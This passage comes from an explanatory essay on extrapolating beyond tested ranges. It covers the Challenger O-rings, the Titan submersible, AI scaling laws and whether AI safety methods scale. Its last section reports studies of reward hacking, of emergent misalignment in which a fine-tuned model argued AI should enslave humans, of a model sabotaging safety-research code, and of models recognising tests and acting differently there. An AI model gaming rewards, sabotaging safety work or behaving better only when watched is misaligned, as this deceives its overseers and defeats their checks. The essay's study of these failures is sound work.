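| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 tries. Junker (1998) points out that NASA also raised the pressure of its leak tests over the years, which may have damaged the seals. But the pattern persists among the 15 flights tested at the highest pressure. Six of those had damage, including all four of the coldest, which would happen by chance about once in 90 tries.

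In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of these flights. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve to the probability of an event, and obtained

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156T

Here p is the chance that any one of the six main O-rings in these joints shows damage, and T is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent. The slope has a standard error of about 0.047, so the data support an effect of temperature but leave its size uncertain. The ranges below use the standard approximation for a 95 per cent confidence interval.

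| Temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number damaged, out of six | 95 per cent range for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 5% | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 | 1.0 to 5.9 |

At 31°F the range is from one damaged ring to almost all six. Even that range assumes the curve keeps its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, although the earlier launches covered a span of only 28 degrees. The damage counts are also uncertain. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two published versions, one listing two damaged rings on the coldest earlier flight and the other five. Fitting the curve to the second version raises the estimate at 31°F from 82 to 99 per cent.

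A damaged O-ring did not necessarily mean disaster. Dalal and his colleagues put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, and 2 per cent or more at 60°F. If the chance at 31°F was only 13 per cent, *Challenger* would probably have survived the launch, and managers could then have cited the flight as evidence that cold did no harm. But even without an exact forecast, they had a reason to wait, because every earlier flight below 65°F had come back with damaged seals.

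Before the Challenger accident, some officials treated earlier damage to the space shuttle's O-rings as proof of a safety margin. On one flight, hot gas eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so the officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the designers had never intended the rings to erode at all. Nobody could predict how deep the erosion would be on the next flight without knowing why it varied.

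### The *Titan* submersible

*Titan* was a small submersible that the American company OceanGate built to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,840 metres down. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard.

Deep-diving submersibles usually carry their occupants in a steel or titanium sphere, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. *Titan* had a carbon-fibre cylinder with five-inch walls, glued at each end to a titanium ring that held a titanium dome. Carbon fibre is strong for its weight and works well in aircraft cabins, where the pressure stretches it, but at depth the sea compresses it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) finds that no recognised national or international standard approves carbon-fibre hulls for submersibles.

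OceanGate had strong warnings from its own tests. The figures below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

| Hull or model | Calculated implosion depth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One-third-scale model of the first design, 2016 | 13,200 m | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| First full-sized hull, 2018–19 | 13,200 m | Cracked after test dives as deep as 4,000 m |
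| One-third-scale model of the second design, July 2020 | 7,500 m | Imploded at 2,800 m |
| Another model of the second design, August 2020 | 7,500 m | OceanGate stopped the test at 2,500 m because failure was near |
| Second full-sized hull, 2021–23 | 7,500 m | Withstood 4,200 m in a test chamber, later imploded at about 3,350 m |

An exact small copy should implode at the same depth as the full-sized hull. The two models that imploded failed at 32 and 37 per cent of the calculated depth, so either the calculations were badly wrong or the models were far weaker than designed. The calculations assumed perfectly shaped hulls and perfectly aligned fibres, with a standard allowance for small irregularities. The 2020 models had wrinkles in the carbon fibre, which OceanGate blamed for their failure.

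The company then switched to building the cylinder in five one-inch layers, curing each before adding the next. It made the full-sized hull this way without first building a model by the same method. After the accident, investigators examined pieces trimmed from the ends of that hull and found wrinkles there too, and gaps in the glue between layers, one of them 0.6 inches long.

The new hull withstood a test-chamber pressure equivalent to 4,200 metres, only 9 per cent deeper than the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate had originally aimed for 10,000 dives but never tested how many the hull could survive. The U.S. Coast Guard says the company also did not test the strength of the carbon fibre itself, although Boeing had recommended this in a 2013 study. Boeing's design had a wall seven inches thick. OceanGate made 11 test dives with the new hull, none deeper than 170 metres, before leaving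 for the wreck.

The company relied on sensors instead of these tests. Acoustic sensors monitored the hull for the sound of breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how far it deformed. On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive, people inside and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. The working acoustic sensors recorded a burst of noise, and some strain readings jumped. Three of the eight acoustic sensors recorded nothing, and the Coast Guard concluded that they had probably been dead all season.

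OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Rush attributed the bang to the hull shifting in its frame. The submersible went back to the wreck twice that month.

The company had plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. The NTSB plotted the same readings against depth and found that strain had risen in a straight line before the bang, but followed a curve near the surface afterwards. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated.

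Separated layers buckle more easily because a wall's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness. A solid five-inch wall has a relative stiffness of 5³ = 125. The hull's wreckage had separated between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 3 and 4, which would leave walls of one, two and two inches. Their combined stiffness is 1³ + 2³ + 2³ = 17, about 14 per cent of the original. The layers had presumably separated much less in July 2022, since the hull survived two more dives to the wreck.

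The acoustic alarm never gave a warning. OceanGate had set its thresholds using the first hull and the 2020 models, none of which had the layered construction of the final hull, so those thresholds were also an extrapolation. A Boeing engineer told the Coast Guard that a hull could buckle without triggering the alarm.

Investigators differ on how the damage grew. The NTSB saw no further change in the strain readings on the next three dives and thinks something else weakened the hull before its final dive. *Titan* had spent months outdoors in a Newfoundland winter, and a ship had then towed it about 2,900 nautical miles across open ocean. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in 2026, concludes that damage probably accumulated with every dive. The strain gauges covered only parts of the hull, so their steady readings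 do not rule this out. On either account, the July readings were reason enough to take the hull out of service.

### What makes an extension safer

Small steps give engineers a chance to notice an effect while it is still minor. For example, making a bookshelf 10 per cent longer increases its sag by 46 per cent, whereas doubling its length makes it sag sixteen times as much. A large step can also succeed if the design has enough in reserve, as the George Washington Bridge did.

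Small steps can also mislead engineers. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes a pattern called "drift into failure", in which an organisation judges each change by whether the last one caused trouble and loses sight of how far it has moved from the original design. Suspension-bridge designers drifted like this as they gave up Roebling's precautions one at a time. Engineers who take small steps therefore have to measure the result of each one and compare it with both the original design and the previous step.

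Tests help most when they reproduce the conditions and construction of the real object. Regulators began to require pressure tests for boilers, wind-tunnel tests for bridges and full-scale fatigue tests for aircraft only after people had died or a bridge had fallen. Each test covers the failure mode that led to it and may miss a different one. OceanGate's 2020 models gave a useful warning about the old manufacturing method, but could not show whether the new one was sound.

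Instruments are useful only if a fault develops slowly enough for people to act and they have agreed beforehand which reading will make them stop. *Titan*'s strain gauges showed signs of damage 11 months before the hull imploded. Thiokol's engineers had a clear limit of 53°F, but their managers abandoned it under pressure the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

The consequences of a failure also matter. Fairbairn could crush dozens of tubes and learn from every one, and the swaying of the Millennium Bridge led to a closure and repairs. In contrast, *Titan* had a pilot aboard on all 11 of its early test dives, and any hull failure at depth would have killed everyone inside. OceanGate could have tested an empty hull of the final type to destruction in a pressure chamber, though it would have lost that hull.

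Independent reviewers can ask for such a test when a company would rather not pay for it. According to the NTSB, all nine other crewed submersibles that could reach 4,000 metres had either met a military standard or been reviewed by a classification society, an independent body that checks vessels against technical rules. OceanGate gave up on classification in 2018, and Rush told a colleague in the industry that it was too expensive.

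A reviewer also needs enough knowledge to question the design and enough independence to reject it. The engineers who reviewed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could have objected, but they deferred to Moisseiff. OceanGate's first director of engineering refused to approve the summer 2019 expedition to the *Titanic* after the first hull cracked that year, and the company dismissed him shortly afterwards.

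## AI scaling laws as empirical rules

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cost so much to train that developers can usually train the full-size model only once. They plan that training run with scaling laws fitted to much smaller models, so they always have to extrapolate when planning a record-sized model.

### Training and loss

A language model can contain billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. To train it, developers split a huge collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, and developers don't write grammar or facts into the model by hand.

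*Loss* is the model's average error in predicting text. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing at random would give a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 is equivalent to guessing at random among about seven tokens.

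### The scaling formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β relates a language model's loss, L, to its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people can continue a sentence in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited text. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

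If E is 1.7, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and both exponents are one third, the loss is 2.1. Making the model eight times larger and training it on eight times as much text halves both terms and lowers the loss to 1.9. This takes 64 times as much computation, and another 64-fold increase lowers the loss only to 1.8.

Researchers understand fairly well why the formula has three terms, but they find it harder to explain why two of them are power laws. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), one popular suggestion is that these come from power laws in the text itself. For example, under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a large body of text appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. A model can learn common patterns from a little text, but it needs far more for each of the many rare ones to appear often enough. *From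 Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) turns this idea into a chain of theorems, but they do not predict the exact exponents that researchers measure.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. They used these two properties to predict the exponent for training data, without fitting anything to the models' losses. The predictions closely matched the results of models they trained on two small collections, TinyStories and WikiText. Their theory does not cover the exponent for model size.

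*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general mechanisms determine the exponents, while a model's design and data change only coefficients such as A and B. If this hypothesis is correct, developers could reuse the exponents across designs. For now, the scaling formula is mostly an empirical rule, and unlike Euler's column formula, it has no accepted derivation from which developers could work out its limits.

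### How Kaplan's rule made models too large

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. The total computing C is therefore about 6ND. If the developer substitutes D = C/6N into the scaling formula and looks for the lowest loss, the best model size grows as

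N ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β)

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and the model and its training text should grow at the same rate.

Kaplan and colleagues studied this question two years before Hoffmann's team, using a different formula. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and concluded that *a* should be about 0.73. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict their exponents, since their loss fell slightly faster with more data than with more parameters. But larger models also learned more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop early.

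The table compares the two rules for a developer who has 1,000 times more computing.

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for model size | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Growth in parameters | 155 times | 32 times |
| Growth in training tokens | 6.5 times | 32 times |
| Tokens per parameter | Falls to about 1/24 | Unchanged |

Kaplan's rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in Kaplan's experiments. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and about 1.1 training tokens per parameter.

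Hoffmann's team, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any model reached for each amount of computing gave 0.50. Fixing nine computing budgets and varying the model's size within each gave 0.49. Fitting the scaling formula gave 0.46.

They then tested the result outside their fitted range, using Gopher's computing budget, which was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in the fit. They used it to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher. The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but it does not show that 70 billion parameters was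 the best size, which the fitted formula had put at 40 billion.

The mistake wasted computing but caused no accident. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the waste by dividing the computing used under Kaplan's rule by the amount needed under Hoffmann's rule to reach the same loss. Oversized models also take more computing to run, about four times as much per token for a model four times as large. The models still worked, though, and a single well-designed training run was enough to expose the error.

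### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model, however briefly it trained.

Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages.

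| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counts the computing in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortens the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lowers the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tunes other training settings to each model's size instead | 0.50 |

The first figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team got 0.88 from their direct fit, before adjusting for the number of tokens processed at each step. The correction Hoffmann's team had favoured made little difference, and the figure in the last row reaches 0.50 without it.

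The other mistakes mainly affected the smallest models. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models but about 90 per cent for the smaller ones. The *warm-up*, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models had to train for longer than they otherwise needed in order to complete it. This made the best amount of training text look too large at low compute budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly as budgets rose. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also traced the gap to what Kaplan's team left out when counting the parameters and compute of small models.

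The rule was therefore already wrong inside its tested range, but the error did little harm there. An error at one end of a fitted line tilts the whole line, so the gap between predicted and actual results widens as developers extend it.

Researchers still disagree about which details matter most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that how they counted parameters made little difference, provided they searched thoroughly for the best training settings. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations, they fit a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and it stayed accurate up to 268 million, about eight times the largest model in the fit.

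They also found that the law became unreliable much further out. When they fitted it to several independent sets of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out because the estimates of E varied greatly. E matters little while the other two terms are large, so small models provide little information about it. But it determines where the curve levels off, which matters most for very large models.

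The best balance between model size and training data is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that raises the combined size and data terms to a further power. At the computing budgets of the largest current models, this formula and Hoffmann's give optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of 100.

### Why smooth loss does not give smooth abilities

Developers care about loss mainly because they hope it reflects performance on *downstream tasks*, practical tasks such as answering questions or writing code. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a particular task may depend on a small share of that text. Loss also does not measure whether a model behaves safely.

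Scoring methods can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer needs 20 steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

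A developer who saw only models in the first row might conclude that they could not do the task at all.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to *emergent* abilities, tasks on which models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring, as in the table, and disappear with partial credit. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) review this dispute in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and note that changing the scoring removes only some of the jumps. Partial credit can help forecasters see progress earlier, but someone who needs the whole answer to be right still has to know when the model will start getting it right.

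### Predicting performance on downstream tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho also checked how often performance follows a predictable curve. They used results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks, including well-known tests of reading and common sense. Several research groups had proposed that task performance y follows a simple formula such as

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the model's loss on a fixed sample of text, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly enough to fit. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

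The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on text from C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner.

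They then compared ten tasks that both research groups had used, and three showed clearly different trends between the groups. One was CommonsenseQA, where performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was clearer in the other study, which covered a wider range.

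The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of experiments, and the researchers accept that better methods might raise it. It is the share of tasks that followed a smooth curve, not the share of forecasts for a larger model that came true. The result is still discouraging, because this kind of forecast requires at least a smooth curve.

Loss is more useful for comparing models. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper cites evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. Their own models fit this pattern on several simple tasks. A developer can therefore use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. The pattern does not hold when the training data changes.

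### A trend that sped up

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks ability directly instead of predicting it from loss. Its measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. A time horizon of two hours therefore refers to the person's working time, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

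METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model several times on each task and fits the kind of curve that Dalal and his colleagues used for *Challenger*'s O-rings:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b ln t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes, and a and b are fitted numbers. p is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is e^(a/b).

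In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the best models had reached about an hour. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found that the doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days, or about six and a half months. But METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

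Extending the older rate from a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 gives just under nine hours for November 2026, about a third of the measured figure. The newer rate gives about 48 hours, which is too high, so the faster pace cannot have applied throughout the 20 months. Over a year, the older rate multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 and the newer one by 10.

Updating the starting point reduced the error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The older rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a possible speed-up. Within weeks a new model scored about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast had been much too low. But the November figure is close to her guess, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

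METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The fit does not show how long the rate will last, because the curve describes progress over time without including its causes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Developers have targeted these fields, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

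Some of the change could also come from how it is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This would have made growth look faster before the best models passed 30 minutes, which they had done by March 2025, so it cannot explain the recent speed-up.

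The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR warned that its older set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

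Time horizons on METR's tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies, using time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

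### What developers have forecast well

Scaling laws have the best record when predicting loss. With careful tuning, a law fitted to small models predicted the loss of models about eight times larger. Hoffmann's rule for dividing a computing budget also passed one demanding test, at nearly 200 times the computing used in one of its fits, although that test could not identify the exact best model size. Both successes used familiar training methods, and the *Skaling* result is a reason for caution about applying the same rule to today's largest models.

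Forecasts of what a model will be able to do are much less dependable. Most of the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined did not follow a curve that a developer could safely extend. Time horizons kept growing, as METR's older trend predicted, but faster than it predicted. A developer who relied on that trend to schedule safety tests would have expected models to do nine-hour tasks when they could already do some that take people 27 hours.

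## Whether safety methods keep working as AI models grow stronger

Developers who cannot predict what a model will be able to do also cannot list in advance everything it might do wrong. They rely on training methods and tests that worked on earlier, weaker models.

### How developers shape and check behaviour

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue an insult as readily as a polite answer. To change this, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict those choices. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

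1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same year Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced human ratings of harmfulness with ratings from a model that compared answers against written principles.

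Before release, developers question the model and place it in simulated situations where it could misbehave. After release, they search records of its use and investigate incidents. *Misalignment* is behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes tests for it as "still nascent". These tests have to establish what a model will do when it gets the chance, which is harder than establishing what it can do.

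Both the training and the tests are empirical rules. Nobody can derive from the training procedure how a model will act in a new situation. Developers trust the procedure because earlier models mostly behaved well after it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's previous models as one of four reasons for thinking severe hidden misalignment very unlikely in its models. The limitations it lists include the possibility that the relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. The tested range consists largely of weaker models that worked on shorter tasks and gave answers people could judge more easily.

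### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

A reward model only approximates human judgement. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then selected answers that scored highly on a smaller model, or trained a language model to produce them, and tracked how the large reward model scored those answers.

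The simplest method generates n answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. The gain in true quality, R, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted numbers. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality (R) |
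|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The small reward model's own score rises all the way down the table. A developer who had tried only up to 16 answers would have seen true quality improve at every step, with no sign that it would later fall.

Choosing the answer with the highest score favours both good answers and answers that the reward model scores too highly. If the model's errors were equally large everywhere, harder selection would usually still improve quality, only more slowly. But harder selection pushes the reward model out of its tested range by favouring answers unlike those it was trained on, where its errors are larger.

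Encouragingly, Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models, and reward models trained on more ratings, allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found that quality also rose and then fell with newer methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Much recent training rewards a model for completing tasks that a computer can check. But a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, and developers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns its reward this way. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 assessment of several security incidents that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

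### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers cannot train a model on every situation, so they have to assume that training on some will shape its behaviour in others. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that this carry-over can go badly wrong. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them, then asked it open questions unrelated to programming.

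On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The rate was about 6 per cent on a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, so it depended a good deal on which questions were asked.

The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same flawed code with requests saying the code was for a computer security class. Neither kind of training made the models broadly misaligned. Since the flawed code alone was not enough, the apparent intention to deceive the user seems to have made the difference.

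GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, hardly changed after the same training, so a developer who had tested the procedure only on that model would have thought it harmless. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice and other harmful text instead of code.

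Reward hacking, or cheating on training tasks, can arise in ordinary training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks where cheating was possible. After the model learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12 per cent of trials.

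The researchers then applied standard safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned on longer tasks with tools. The safety training had worked in the situations it covered, and the chat tests covered the same situations.

They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although it still cheated. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the effect of harmful narrow training. Both remedies are easier to apply when developers know about the problem.

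### Errors on longer tasks

Safety tests on short tasks can miss risks that accumulate over longer ones. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the other steps, it will do so at least once in about 1 per cent of ten-step tasks and 63 per cent of thousand-step tasks. Models now work on tasks that take people many hours, so a task can be too long for earlier safety results to apply, even if the model hasn't changed since it was tested.

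The kind of error may change too. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error a model repeats each time it attempts the same task, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*. Across the tasks and leading models they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent.

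If this pattern continues, failures on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A developer would need many trials to find them, because one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good. But the measure does not capture how much harm an error does, and some serious failures have been highly consistent.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is informative if the model behaves in it as it would in use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations of a certain kind, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90 per cent of tests. The tests will show a rate of 1 per cent. The developer has measured something that differs from what goes into service, as happened with the Comet's overloaded test section.

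Tests can also overstate the danger. A model that takes a situation for a simulation may act recklessly because it expects no real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and programming sessions. A model read each record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The record's score was the share of "test" answers. The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

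The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83, and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.88 to 0.89. Part of Anthropic's increase may come from model size, because its lowest score came from Haiku, its small model.

Measuring how well a model recognises a test is difficult. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08. All the models also tended to judge records produced by Claude as more like real use. And the benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted or changes its behaviour.

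Anthropic has tried to measure that last step by examining its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the figures in the company's November system card, the document it publishes with a new model. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each test record, and a second model judges whether awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice. The second model judged that it had in 43 per cent of records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

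cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader cannot correct the test results. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so reliably, recognising tests would do no harm.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that behaviour changes little when reasoning models say they are being tested. It also describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This shows that behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour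 in use, and that developers can sometimes expose the difference. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

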